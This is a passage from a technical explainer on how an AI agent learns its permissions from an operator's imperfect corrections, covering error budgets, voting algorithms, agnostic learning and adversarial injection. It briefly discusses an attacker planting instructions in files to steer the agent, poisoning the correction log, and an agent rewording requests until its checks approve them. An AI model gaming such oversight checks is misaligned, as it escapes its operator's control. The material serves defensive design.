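| 5% | 5 | 11 | 99.6% |
| 6.4% | 6.4 | 13 | 99.5% |

At an error rate of 1%, a budget equal to the expected number of errors (k = 1) is enough only 74% of the time.

The designer should use the upper end of the estimated range for η. The pilot review gave an estimate of 3%, with an interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. A budget of 8 is very likely to be enough at 3%, but the probability falls to 81% if the true rate is 6.4%. For the counting test, the budget only has to cover false approvals. Because these made up five of the six mistakes in the pilot sample, the budget could only drop from 8 to 7 at the estimated rates.

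The budget also has to grow with the log. If the operator gives 500 answers with an error rate of 1%, a budget of 4 is enough only about 44% of the time. A log of 1,000 corrections needs a budget of about 18. This is a smaller share of the log than 4 out of 100, so a longer log still lets the agent do more. But raising the budget brings back rules that the learner had deleted, which is another reason to keep the whole log, and the agent may have to ask again about requests it used to handle alone.

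These probabilities assume that errors are independent. If any dependence between errors is possible, the probability that more than k corrections are wrong can be as high as nη/(k + 1). For 100 corrections, an error rate of 1% and k = 4, this is 20%, compared with 0.3% for independent errors. Raising k protects poorly against misunderstandings, because an operator who believes that production is a simulation can make all k allowed errors in one afternoon.

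### When the mistakes exceed the budget

If the operator makes more than k mistakes, Vₖ loses the true rule, and the learner can then fail as silently as under exact elimination. Suppose that after wrongly approving a read of public data in production, the operator also wrongly approves a write to it there. With k = 1, only ⟨?, ?, public⟩ and ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ remain. Both permit reading and writing public data anywhere, so the agent has the same unauthorised access to production that exact elimination gave it after one mistake.

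Exceeding the budget doesn't always cause harm. The counting test fails only if more than k approvals break the same requirement of the true rule. Suppose the true rule is ⟨read, sandbox, ?⟩ and k = 1. The learner is still safe after two false approvals, one for a write in the sandbox and one for a read in production, because each breaks a different requirement.

The learner can give some warning by tracking how many corrections the best-fitting rule in the class disagrees with. If the true rule is in the class, at least that many corrections must be wrong. A designer who set k = 4 and sees this number reach 3 should review the log before the learner becomes unsafe. But a low number doesn't prove that the learner is safe. In the example with two false approvals, the number is still zero because "anything public" fits all five corrections.

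If every rule disagrees with more than k corrections, the soft version space is empty, and the designer has to look for the cause, as after an ordinary collapse. Raising k until some rule fits would hide the cause. The designer can start by reviewing the corrections that the best-fitting rules disagree with.

The learner can also fail to detect that its class lacks the true rule, because the budget allows the disagreements. Balcan and colleagues extend their analysis to this case, but with a weaker guarantee. Their learner can make a mistake, but only where every low-error rule in the class makes the same one. A permission-learning agent may therefore do something the operator forbids if all the rules that nearly fit her answers permit it.

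## Letting the candidate rules vote

Under the unanimity rule, the agent has to ask if even one remaining candidate disagrees with the others. The file agent's soft version space with k = 1 contained six rules, which agreed on only one of the eight possible requests. A designer who finds this too restrictive can give each rule one vote and have the learner follow the majority. This needs only one operator, unlike a majority vote among several people.

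### The halving algorithm

The halving algorithm keeps an ordinary version space and gives the majority verdict of the rules in it. When the operator's answer arrives, the algorithm deletes every rule that disagrees with it. A majority vote that differs from her answer counts as a mistake.

If some rule in the class fits all her answers, the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Each mistake means that at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the algorithm deletes them. It can do this only log₂|H| times before a single rule is left. The limit is four mistakes for 28 rules and 31 for the 3.5 billion rules with twenty attributes. Bressan, Esposito and Thiessen (2024) credit the algorithm to Barzdin (1972) and Littlestone (1988) in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs*.

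Voting does not protect the true rule, because the algorithm still deletes a rule the first time it disagrees with the operator. The next table shows the votes on the file agent's four requests.

| Correction | Votes to permit | Votes to deny | Rules left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve: read, sandbox, public | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2. Deny: write, production, private | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3. Approve, wrongly: read, production, public | 3 | 4 | 3 |
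| 4. Approve: write, sandbox, public | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The majority votes correctly on the third request, but the operator wrongly corrects it. The algorithm counts the vote as a mistake and deletes the four rules in the majority, including the true rule. After the fourth correction, only "anything public" remains, so the agent has the same unauthorised access to production as before.

*On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) describes a variant with the same mistake limit that deletes rules only when the operator's answer contradicts the vote. A wrong answer therefore does no harm if the majority agrees with it, but if the majority is right, the variant deletes the true rule. On the file agent's log, the third vote would be a four-to-four tie, and a learner that breaks ties by denying would again lose the true rule.

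### Deleting a rule only after several disagreements

One repair is to delete a rule only once it has disagreed with the operator K times. The remaining candidates then form the soft version space with k = K − 1, but the learner follows their majority vote instead of requiring them all to agree.

The number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to K. Suppose A rules remain. Until half of them are gone, each mistaken vote gives more than A/4 of them another disagreement. The A rules can have at most A · K disagreements in total, so fewer than 4K mistakes are enough to remove half of them. Reducing the whole class to one rule therefore takes at most about 4K · log₂|H| mistakes. For K = 2 and 28 rules, the limit is about 38 mistakes.

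*Learning what to remember* (2022) analyses an algorithm of this kind, which removes an expert (a candidate in the vote) after it makes M mistakes. When every expert has made M mistakes, the algorithm resets all the counts to zero. Between resets, it makes at most 6M⌈log N⌉ mistakes, where N is the number of experts. A permission learner shouldn't reset itself this way, because when every rule has made M mistakes, the learner has collapsed, and a reset would hide the cause.

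A fixed K also becomes too small as the log grows. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) instead uses a share of answers, eliminating an expert when its accuracy falls below 1 − δ/(8 log n), where n is the number of experts and δ is the share of mistakes the designer will accept. For 28 rules and δ = 10%, with base-2 logarithms, the limit is an accuracy of 99.74%. A rule with one disagreement is below this limit until it has judged 385 requests, so early in the log a single disagreement removes a rule, as in exact elimination. A designer who uses a share should therefore wait for enough answers before deleting any rule.

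Balcan and Hanneke (2011), in *Robust Interactive Learning*, avoid this problem by testing rules on batches of mistakes. Their generalised halving algorithm also asks a different kind of question. It shows the operator a group of requests and asks her to point out one that the vote got wrong. For permissions, a round would work like this:

1. The learner draws N small random groups from a pool of requests. In each group, it shows her the requests that the vote permits and asks for one that she would deny. If there is none, it asks for one that she would permit among those that the vote denies.
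2. If she finds a mistake in more than a third of the groups, the learner deletes every rule that is wrong on more than N/9 of the mistakes she found. It then starts another round with the remaining rules.
3. Otherwise it stops and keeps the current vote.

The groups are so small that each has at most a 1/16 chance of containing a request on which the best rule disagrees with the operator. With enough groups, the best rule is therefore very unlikely to make more than N/9 errors. Each deletion still removes at least a quarter of the rules, because at least half of the rules are wrong whenever the majority is wrong. If more than three quarters of the rules had made at most N/9 errors each, the total number of errors would be too small for this to be true.

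Because the groups are random, they also check requests on which all the candidates agree. But if the best rule disagrees with 1% of the operator's answers, the groups contain six requests each, and the guarantee still allows the resulting vote to be wrong on almost 10% of the pool. The proof requires the disagreement rate to be at most 1/32, or about 3.1%, while the pilot review put her error rate between 1.4% and 6.4%. The proof also assumes that she finds a mistake whenever a group contains one, which may not be true if she skims a page of requests.

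### Weighted majority

The other repair never deletes a rule. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) introduced this method, in which every rule starts with a weight of 1 and the learner follows the side with the larger total weight. When the vote is mistaken, the learner multiplies the weight of each rule that was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1, so, in the paper's words, "no single inconsistency can eliminate a function."

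The proof of the mistake bound for β = 1/2 takes four steps. Let m be the number of times the best rule disagrees with the operator, and M the number of mistakes the vote makes.

1. The total weight at the start is |H|.
2. When the vote is mistaken, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most |H| · (3/4)ᴹ.
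3. The learner halves the best rule's weight at most m times, so that weight is at least (1/2)ᵐ.
4. One rule can't weigh more than all of them together, so (1/2)ᵐ ≤ |H| · (3/4)ᴹ. Solving for M gives

M ≤ (m + log₂|H|) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 · (m + log₂|H|)

For other multipliers, the same argument gives

M ≤ ( log₂|H| + m · log₂(1/β) ) / log₂( 2/(1 + β) )

Setting β = 0 turns the method back into halving. The best rule's weight then falls to zero at its first disagreement, and the bound no longer limits the number of mistakes.

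The choice of β matters in both directions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that a small β cuts weights quickly and can leave the vote to a few rules, whereas with a large β two poor rules can outvote a good one. Their own method lets the multiplier change over time. It assumes a budget k for the best rule's disagreements and replaces each rule with many variants, each of which reverses the rule's verdict on a different selection of at most k requests. One of these variants is right every time, so the learner can run the halving algorithm on the variants. A rule's weight is the number of its variants that remain, which is a sum of binomial coefficients, and the method needs no list of variants to compute it. It makes at most q mistakes, where q is the largest whole number that satisfies

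q ≤ log₂|H| + log₂( C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k) )

The table gives the resulting limits for a class of 28 rules.

| Best rule's disagreements | Halved weights | Best fixed β | Binomial weights | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 30 | 29 | 26 | 20 |

The last column is 2k + log₂|H|, rounded down. Littlestone and Warmuth proved that for some sets of 28 rules, no deterministic learner can promise fewer mistakes. They also give a randomised version that avoids the factor of 2, and its error rate can come close to the best rule's. It permits a request with probability equal to the share of the weight held by rules that permit it, so an agent could take a doubtful action by chance. Randomising still leaves some loss. *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (2018) proves a lower bound on the expected loss of any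 forecaster, using an opponent who splits equally good experts as evenly as possible in each round.

The starting weights needn't be equal. If a rule starts with a share s of the total, log₂(1/s) replaces log₂|H| in its bound, so a designer can favour restrictive rules, and the bound will be only slightly larger if she is wrong. Littlestone and Warmuth handle an infinite list of rules by giving the i-th rule a starting weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). A designer who worries that the true rule lies outside a small class could add more complicated rules at the end of such a list.

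They also adapt the method to cases where the best rule changes, such as when the operator adopts a new policy. The learner stops reducing a rule's weight once it falls below a minimum share of the total, so that every rule can recover quickly. If the learner halves weights and uses a minimum of 0.1/|H|, the 28-rule learner makes at most 28 mistakes per policy when the operator's answers are right, compared with at most 11 for a single policy without the minimum. The method works without any signal that the policy has changed.

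Computation is a harder limit than the number of mistakes. Bressan and colleagues note that standard voting methods typically need time proportional to the number of rules in every round, which is impractical for 3.5 billion rules. For their own problem, they write each rule as a union of a few simple sets and use Winnow, an older algorithm, to weight those sets instead of whole rules. This also suits conjunctive permission rules, because such a rule denies a request exactly when the request breaks at least one requirement. With twenty two-valued attributes, the learner would need about 40 weights. However, the mistake bound is weaker, because the number of simple sets in the union multiplies both the best rule's mistakes and the logarithm.

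### What a mistake bound leaves out

Six rules disagree with at most one of the file agent's four corrections, and they can vote on the request that the operator wrongly approved, which is to read public data in production. Four of them permit it: ⟨?, ?, public⟩, ⟨read, ?, ?⟩, ⟨read, ?, public⟩ and ⟨?, ?, ?⟩. Only the true rule and ⟨?, sandbox, public⟩ deny it. The majority therefore repeats her error by four votes to two, even though the budget of one was large enough to keep the true rule among the candidates.

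The bounds don't rule this out, because they limit the vote's total mistakes, not how many of them permit forbidden actions. If a learner can make up to 13 mistakes, all 13 may be unauthorised writes. The bounds also count mistakes against the operator's answers, so permitting the read in production isn't counted as a mistake, because she approved it. When mistakes are counted against the true rule, the limit is M plus the number of wrong corrections.

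Another difficulty is that the bounds assume an answer after every verdict. An agent that acts alone gets no answer, so no weight changes and it can repeat the same forbidden action indefinitely. Theorists call a related problem "apple tasting", because someone who sorts apples finds out whether one is bad only by tasting it. For a permission learner, asking the operator corresponds to tasting. In this setting, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives a learner whose number of mistakes after T rounds is at most of the order of

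√( T · (k + log n) )

for n experts, the best of which makes at most k mistakes. With an answer every time, the limit would be of the order of k + log n, however long the learner runs. The square root can't be improved in general for classes with at least T rules. Random audits supply some of the missing answers, but a designer who quotes the bound of 2.41(m + log₂|H|) for an agent that mostly acts alone is quoting it for the wrong situation.

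The bounds can also fail if the requests depend on the learner. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) studies people who change how they present themselves to get a favourable verdict. In its example, where each rule accepts one position and rejects all others, the halving algorithm can make infinitely many mistakes even though one rule in the class is perfect. Two variants that account for people's reactions before voting also fail. An agent that rewords its requests until the majority accepts them would create a similar problem.

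### Weights from an error rate

If the designer has an estimate of the operator's error rate η, it determines how fast the weights should fall. Suppose that errors are independent. If a given rule is the true one, the probability of seeing answers that disagree with it d times in n corrections is

ηᵈ · (1 − η)ⁿ⁻ᵈ = (1 − η)ⁿ · ( η/(1 − η) )ᵈ

The factor (1 − η)ⁿ is the same for every rule, so only the last factor affects the comparison. Each disagreement multiplies a rule's weight by η/(1 − η). By Bayes' rule, a rule's share of the total weight is the probability that it is the true rule, if the starting weights are sensible and the class contains the true rule.

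In a worst-case analysis, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find that the best fixed multiplier β has the same form, k/(m − k), where k is the best rule's number of disagreements and m is the resulting limit on the vote's mistakes. For 28 rules and k = 1, β is about 0.12, close to the 1/9 (about 0.11) that an error rate of 10% gives.

With η = 10% and equal starting weights on all 28 rules, the file agent's four corrections give these weights:

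| Disagreements | Number of rules | Weight of each rule | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 1/9 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 1/81 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 9 | 1/729 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 1/6,561 | under 0.1% |

"Anything public" is the only rule with no disagreements, so it has 60% of the weight. The true rule has one disagreement and keeps 6.7%. To judge a request, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that permit it.

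| Request | Weight that permits it | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| read, sandbox, public | 94.8% | permit |
| write, sandbox, public | 82.3% | permit |
| read, production, public | 82.3% | deny |
| write, production, public | 68.4% | deny |
| read, sandbox, private | 21.0% | permit |
| write, sandbox, private | 14.3% | permit |
| read, production, private | 14.3% | deny |
| write, production, private | 6.9% | deny |

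A simple weighted majority would permit everything public and again give the agent access to production. A stricter threshold can't separate the good approval from the bad one, because the log contains one approval for writing in the sandbox and one for reading in production, and both get 82.3% of the weighted vote. At a threshold of 95%, the agent would ask about all eight requests.

The weights recover as the operator gives correct answers. After the operator approves writing private data in the sandbox and denies writing public data in production, the true rule has 57% of the weight, and rules that permit reading public data in production have only 27%. With a threshold of 95%, the agent would still ask about everything, whereas the unanimity rule with k = 1 now permits everything in the sandbox. The budget gives a quicker result because it is based on the assumption that at most one answer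 is wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of at most one wrong answer in six corrections is only 89%.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A designer can derive the threshold from two costs. Let F be the cost of a forbidden action, Q the cost of a needless question, and p the share of the weight that permits the request. If the weights are right, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, and asking has an expected cost of p · Q. Acting is cheaper when

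p > F / (F + Q)

A threshold of 95% is right if a forbidden action is 19 times as bad as a needless question. Following the majority means treating them as equally bad, which is hard to justify for almost any permission. If deleting a customer's files is 999 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 99.9%. The designer can use a different threshold for each kind of request, and a separate one for refusing without asking.

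Even with the right weights, a threshold limits only the average share of forbidden actions. At 95%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions on its own could exceed its permissions 50 times and still be within that limit. A vote is therefore unsuitable where a single violation is unacceptable, whatever the cost ratio.

The formula also assumes that asking prevents the forbidden action. If the operator wrongly approves a share α of forbidden requests, asking avoids only 1 − α of the damage, so F · (1 − α) replaces F in the threshold. The testers in the Hyrax report let through about 86% of dangerous commands. At that rate, with a cost ratio of 19, the threshold drops from 95% to about 73%, and the file agent would read production data without asking. The arithmetic is right, because an inattentive operator adds little protection, but the sensible response is to refuse doubtful requests or improve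 the review.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

The assumed error rate, η, can change the verdict even if the log stays the same. The table shows the calculation for four values of η.

| Assumed η | read, sandbox, public | read, production, public | write, production, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 57.7% | 48.6% | 35.1% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| 3% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 88.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.1% |

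Assuming that 33% of corrections are wrong gives the same multiplier as halving the weights. At 1%, a learner with a threshold of 95% lets the agent read and write public data in production. If it also refuses every request that rules with 95% of the weight deny, it behaves the same as exact elimination, because a 1% chance of a wrong correction is too small to change its decisions. At the pilot estimate of 3%, the weight of the rules that permit reading in production falls just below the threshold, so the agent asks first. At 1.4%, the lower end of the pilot's interval, those rules hold 97.3% of the weight and the agent doesn't ask.

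Overestimating η makes the agent ask more often, but it is safer, so the designer should use the upper end of the estimated range, as for the error budget. Each approval of a request multiplies the odds in favour of permitting it by (1 − η)/η. Reading public data in the sandbox needs one more approval to pass the 95% threshold if she assumes η is 10%, and three if she assumes 30%.

The learner can also use separate rates for false approvals and false denials, which were about 15% and 0.6% in the pilot review. An approval then cuts the weight of every rule that denies the request to about 1/7 of its previous value, while a denial cuts the weight of every rule that permits the request to about 1/140. If the operator now correctly denied a request to read public data in production, the share of the weight on rules that permit it would fall to about 2%, compared with 34% under a single rate of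 10%.

No choice of η corrects for errors that depend on each other. If an operator mistakes production for a simulation and twice approves reading public data there, the learner treats her second approval as independent evidence. At η = 10%, that approval raises the permitting share from 82.3% to 97.7%, and the agent stops asking.

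## Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

A weighted vote needs an estimate of the operator's error rate. A learner can avoid needing this estimate by counting how often each candidate rule disagrees with the log and following the rule with the lowest count. A wrong correction then adds one to the true rule's count, but later answers can raise the other rules' counts above it. On the file agent's log, the learner follows the wrong rule after four corrections, as it does under exact elimination, and the true rule after six.

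### What agnostic learning promises

This method is the standard approach to agnostic learning, which doesn't assume that any rule in the class fits the operator's answers. Haussler defined it in 1992, in response to the criticism that real data rarely satisfy that assumption. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie's *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* studied when a computer can do it in reasonable time.

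Let err(h) be the probability that rule h disagrees with the operator's answer on a random request from the agent's traffic. An agnostic learner must return a rule h that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h) ≤ (lowest err of any rule in the class) + ε

The unanimity rule guaranteed that the agent would never take a forbidden action alone. Agnostic learning guarantees only a low average rate of disagreement with the operator's recorded answers, including her mistakes. If the best rule in the class disagrees with 10% of her answers, a learner with ε = 5% may return one that disagrees with 15%.

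The average can also hide errors on the requests that matter most. If the true rule denies only 4% of the traffic, the rule that permits everything is within 5% of perfect, so the learner could return it and still meet the guarantee.

### How many corrections it takes

Suppose first that every correction is right and the class contains the true rule. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of requests fits m random corrections with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule in a class of |H| rules fits them all is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

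m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

For 28 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 127 corrections.

In the agnostic case, even the best rule may disagree with some corrections, so the learner has to estimate each rule's rate of disagreement and compare the estimates. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the true rate, the rule with the fewest disagreements is at most ε worse than the best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, says that one estimate misses by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over all rules gives

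m = (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

For the same 28 rules, this is 5,617 corrections, 44 times as many.

The gap widens as the designer demands more accuracy, because halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Under the agnostic formula, excluding a rule that is worse than the best one on only 0.1% of the traffic takes about 14 million corrections. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, restates the general theorem for classes with a finite VC dimension. In the agnostic case, both the upper and lower bounds on the required sample grow with 1/ε², so no method can avoid the square in general.

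Both formulas also require corrections on randomly chosen requests. A learner that asks only about doubtful cases would estimate disagreement rates from an unrepresentative sample.

### When errors are independent

Most of the increase from 127 to 5,617 pays for making no assumptions about the errors. Suppose instead that the class contains the true rule and the operator errs with probability η on each request, independently of everything else. The true rule then disagrees with a share η of her answers. A rule that differs from the true rule on a share d of requests has

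err = η + (1 − 2η) · d

The true rule has the lowest rate as long as η is below one half, but errors shrink its lead over the others by the factor 1 − 2η. Because the sample size depends on the square of that lead, the number of corrections grows by 1/(1 − 2η)². Angluin and Laird proved this in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Their formula for finding a rule that differs from the true one on at most a share ε of requests is

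m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

This formula is very cautious when errors are rare. A direct calculation bounds the probability that a given wrong rule has no more disagreements than the true rule, and replaces the formula by

m = ln(|H|/δ) / ( ε · (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))) )

The table compares the two for 28 rules and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Error rate | Angluin and Laird's formula | Direct calculation |
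|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,617 | 127 |
| 5% | 6,935 | 225 |
| 10% | 8,777 | 317 |
| 30% | 35,106 | 1,516 |
| 40% | 140,422 | 6,265 |

With independent errors at a rate of 5%, the learner therefore needs fewer than twice as many corrections as with a perfect operator. Exact elimination would almost certainly have lost the true rule by then.

The designer can do even better by choosing the requests. If the learner draws each question uniformly at random from the eight possible requests, any wrong rule has at least a one-in-eight chance of differing from the true one on each question. At an error rate of 5%, 90 corrections then identify the true rule exactly with at least 95% probability. This also solves the problem of rare but dangerous requests, because the learner is equally likely to ask about each request, however rarely the agent makes it.

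The direct calculation still holds if the error rate varies between requests, as long as η is an upper limit on the rate for each one. Heinzler lists this condition as bounded noise, or Massart noise. The operator may be less careful with long commands than with short ones, but she must be right more often than wrong on every kind of request.

Angluin and Laird showed that searching a large class for the best rule is intractable in general, but they also gave an efficient method for a family of rules that includes conjunctions. The method tests each possible requirement separately. If the true rule requires the sandbox, every approval in production is a mistake, so the operator approves only about a share η of production requests. If she approves many more than that, the sandbox isn't a requirement. For twenty two-valued attributes, the learner has to track only 40 such shares.

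### An early experiment with robots

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early system that learned permissions for a physical robot while tolerating some mismatch between rules and examples. The paper simulated a table with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The learner had to discover three rules from examples: never throw away an owned block, never pick up a block belonging to the second person, and never collect a red block.

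For each forbidden example, the learner searched for a general rule that covered it while covering as few allowed examples as possible. It adopted the rule if this overlap was small enough. When an instruction contradicted its current rules, the learner could change the rules or conclude that it was wrong about who owned the block. It changed the rules only if more than 10% of the instructions conflicted with them.

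The permissions in this experiment were correct, but in the noisy condition the learner was only 40% to 80% certain who owned each block. The table gives the average accuracy of the learned rules over 100 trials.

| Share of permissions provided | Ownership certain | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. In a second test, the robot had to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, and someone corrected each mistake. The robot made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that never learned.

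The experiment corresponds to a permission learner whose operator never errs but whose log sometimes records the wrong environment. Tan and colleagues also found that when the data were noisier or scarcer, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones, even when they predicted most permissions correctly. Their robot allowed any action that no rule forbade, so failing to learn a rule led to a forbidden action, whereas the file agent would have asked.

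### When someone chooses the errors

Angluin and Laird's result depends on errors being random. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), studied an attacker who replaces each log entry with probability β and may invent both the request and the answer. They proved that a learner can guarantee an error of at most ε only if

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. More data don't help, as a comparison of two rules shows.

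Suppose the candidates are "sandbox only" and "permit everything", and 5% of genuine requests concern production. The attacker controls 4.8% of the log and fills those entries with production requests, each paired with the false rule's answer. Genuine production requests also make up about 4.8% of the log (5% of the remaining 95.2%). The log then contains as many approvals as denials for production, whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess.

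The learner eventually finds the true rule even if 40% of the answers are wrong, provided the errors are independent. If the errors are instead chosen to mislead the learner, a rate of 6.4%, the upper end of the pilot interval, is enough to make it impossible to guarantee that the learned rule's error rate is below 6.8%.

### When the operator repeats the same mistake

An operator's persistent misunderstanding can do as much damage as an attacker. Suppose the true rule is still "sandbox only", but the operator believes that reading public data in production is harmless and approves it every time. She judges every other request correctly. The request to read public data in production makes up half of the traffic, and the other seven requests make up 1/14 each.

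| Rule | Disagreement with her answers | Forbidden requests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ (the true rule) | 50% | 0 |
| ⟨read, ?, public⟩ | 21% | 1 |
| ⟨?, ?, public⟩ | 21% | 2 |
| ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ | 21% | 2 |
| ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 21% | 4 |

"Anything public" disagrees with her on only three of the rare requests: writing public data in production, and reading or writing private data in the sandbox. The learner therefore chooses it over the true rule, and a longer log makes that choice more certain. Three other rules do equally well, including the one that permits everything. Chance determines which of the four has the fewest disagreements in an actual log, although they have very different consequences for safety.

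The true rule loses here once the misjudged request makes up more than 30% of the traffic. The threshold can be much lower if the agent rarely requests anything else that is forbidden. If the operator never wrongly denies a request, "permit everything" beats the true rule whenever her false approvals outnumber her correct denials, because it disagrees only with her denials. In the pilot sample, she made five false approvals and 29 correct denials, so the true rule would have won. The testers in the Hyrax report approved 86% of dangerous commands, so a learner trained on their answers would prefer "permit everything" to the true rule however rare dangerous commands were.

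The designer gets a warning in the example. The pilot review suggested an error rate of about 3%, but the best rule disagrees with 21% of the answers. A gap this large suggests that the operator is following a policy outside the class. The designer might get no such warning with the Hyrax testers. If 1% of the commands are dangerous and the testers make no other mistakes, "permit everything" disagrees with only 0.14% of the answers.

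### Asking when the best rules disagree

Following one rule is risky when several rules fit almost equally well. Wiener and El-Yaniv extended their noise-free method to this situation in 2011. As Heinzler describes it, the learner discards only rules that do clearly worse than the best one and gives a verdict only where the remaining rules agree. With high probability, each verdict then matches that of the best rule in the class. The method resembles a soft version space, but its allowance starts from the best rule's number of disagreements instead of from zero.

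For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives a suitable allowance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best rule stays in the set if the learner keeps every rule whose share of disagreements exceeds the lowest by at most

2 · √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

after n random corrections. For 28 rules and δ = 0.05, this allows 37 extra disagreements in a log of 100, 118 in a log of 1,000 and 374 in a log of 10,000. With 100 corrections, so many rules remain that the agent has to ask about almost everything.

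This protects against chance but not against a repeated mistake. In a log of 1,000 corrections with the proportions above, the four leading rules each have about 214 disagreements, so the learner keeps rules with up to about 332. It keeps those four and ⟨read, production, public⟩, which has 286, but removes the true rule, which has 500. The five remaining rules agree on only one request, reading public data in production, which they all permit. The agent therefore performs this forbidden action without asking, and asks about every action that is actually permitted. The method's guarantee still holds, since it promises only a verdict that matches the best rules in the class, and here those rules are wrong.

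### When an attacker adds requests

All the sample sizes above also assume that requests come from one fixed distribution. An attacker can break this assumption without changing the operator's answers, for example by planting instructions in a file that make the agent send unusual requests. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this situation. Ordinary requests come from a fixed distribution, the attacker may inject any number of others, and the learner never finds out which are which. The operator's answers are all correct. A wrong verdict always counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only on ordinary requests, because the learner is right to ask the operator about injected ones.

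How well a learner can do depends on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary requests. If it does, its errors need only grow with the logarithm of the number of requests, T. If it doesn't, Edelman and Goel prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that errors of order √T are unavoidable for some classes, even when every answer the learner receives is right. For 10,000 requests, √T is 100.

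We can picture their proof with folders nested at least √T levels deep, each containing at least √T others. The true rule permits only the folders along one hidden path.

1. The attacker divides the T requests into √T blocks of √T requests each. In each block, the requests go to random subfolders of one folder on the path, and only one of those subfolders is permitted.
2. One randomly chosen block is the ordinary traffic. The attacker injects all the others. The learner sees the same requests whichever block is ordinary.
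3. If the learner abstains, the request is ordinary with probability 1/√T, so abstaining has an expected cost of 1/√T.
4. If the learner gives a verdict before it has seen the permitted subfolder, its best guess is "deny", which is wrong with probability of about 1/√T. What it learns in one block doesn't help in the next.
5. Either choice costs on the order of 1/√T per request, which adds up to an order of √T over T requests.

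The proof requires a class that grows with T, so the result doesn't apply to the file agent. There are only eight possible requests, so if the answers are correct, the unanimity rule never errs and asks at most eight questions. The result matters for large classes, such as detailed rules about folders.

Yu and Blanchard, in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that with an unknown distribution, errors can still grow more slowly than T for every class with a finite VC dimension, if the attacker fixes the injections in advance. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, then found the best possible exchange between the two kinds of error. For VC dimension d and any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can achieve

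wrong verdicts of order T^α and needless questions of order d · T^(1−α)

and for some classes no learner can do better. With α = 1/4 and T = 10,000, this means wrong verdicts of the order of 10 and needless questions of the order of 1,000 · d. A designer who fears forbidden actions more than interruptions would choose a small α.

If the learner knows the distribution, Blanchard and colleagues give explicit numbers. The designer chooses a parameter β > 0, and the learner makes at most

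d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

wrong verdicts and on average at most 2T/β needless questions. Their learner tracks a measure of how much the remaining rules can still disagree on random requests. It asks when this measure would stay large after either answer. Otherwise it gives the verdict that would leave the measure larger, so that a mistake at least cuts the measure by a constant factor. A spending limit has d = 1, so for 10,000 requests and β = 10, the learner makes at most 8 wrong verdicts and 2,000 needless questions. With β = 10,000, the limits are 32 and 2.

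These learners get the right answer after every request. Blanchard and colleagues also cover a variant in which the learner gets it only after giving a verdict. A permission learner usually gets an answer only when it asks, so the results don't fit it exactly.

### Injected requests and wrong answers together

Heinzler adds wrong answers to this model. The attacker still chooses some of the requests, and each answer, whether the request is ordinary or injected, is wrong with probability η. The analysis covers rules with a single threshold, such as a spending limit, and assumes that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary requests. The learner works as follows:

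1. It gives a verdict if all remaining limits agree and abstains otherwise.
2. It divides the range of disputed amounts into three parts that are equally likely in ordinary traffic, and collects M = 16 · ln T / (1 − 2η)² answers about amounts in the middle part.
3. It deletes every limit whose share of disagreements with these answers exceeds the lowest share by more than (1 − 2η)/2. Then it repeats the process with the limits that remain.

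The middle part is useful because a limit on the wrong side of it gives the wrong verdict on every amount there. At an error rate of 5%, such a limit disagrees with about 95% of the answers, while the true limit disagrees with about 5%. A batch therefore separates them clearly, even if an attacker chose all the amounts. With high probability, each batch removes at least a third of the disputed range and keeps the true limit.

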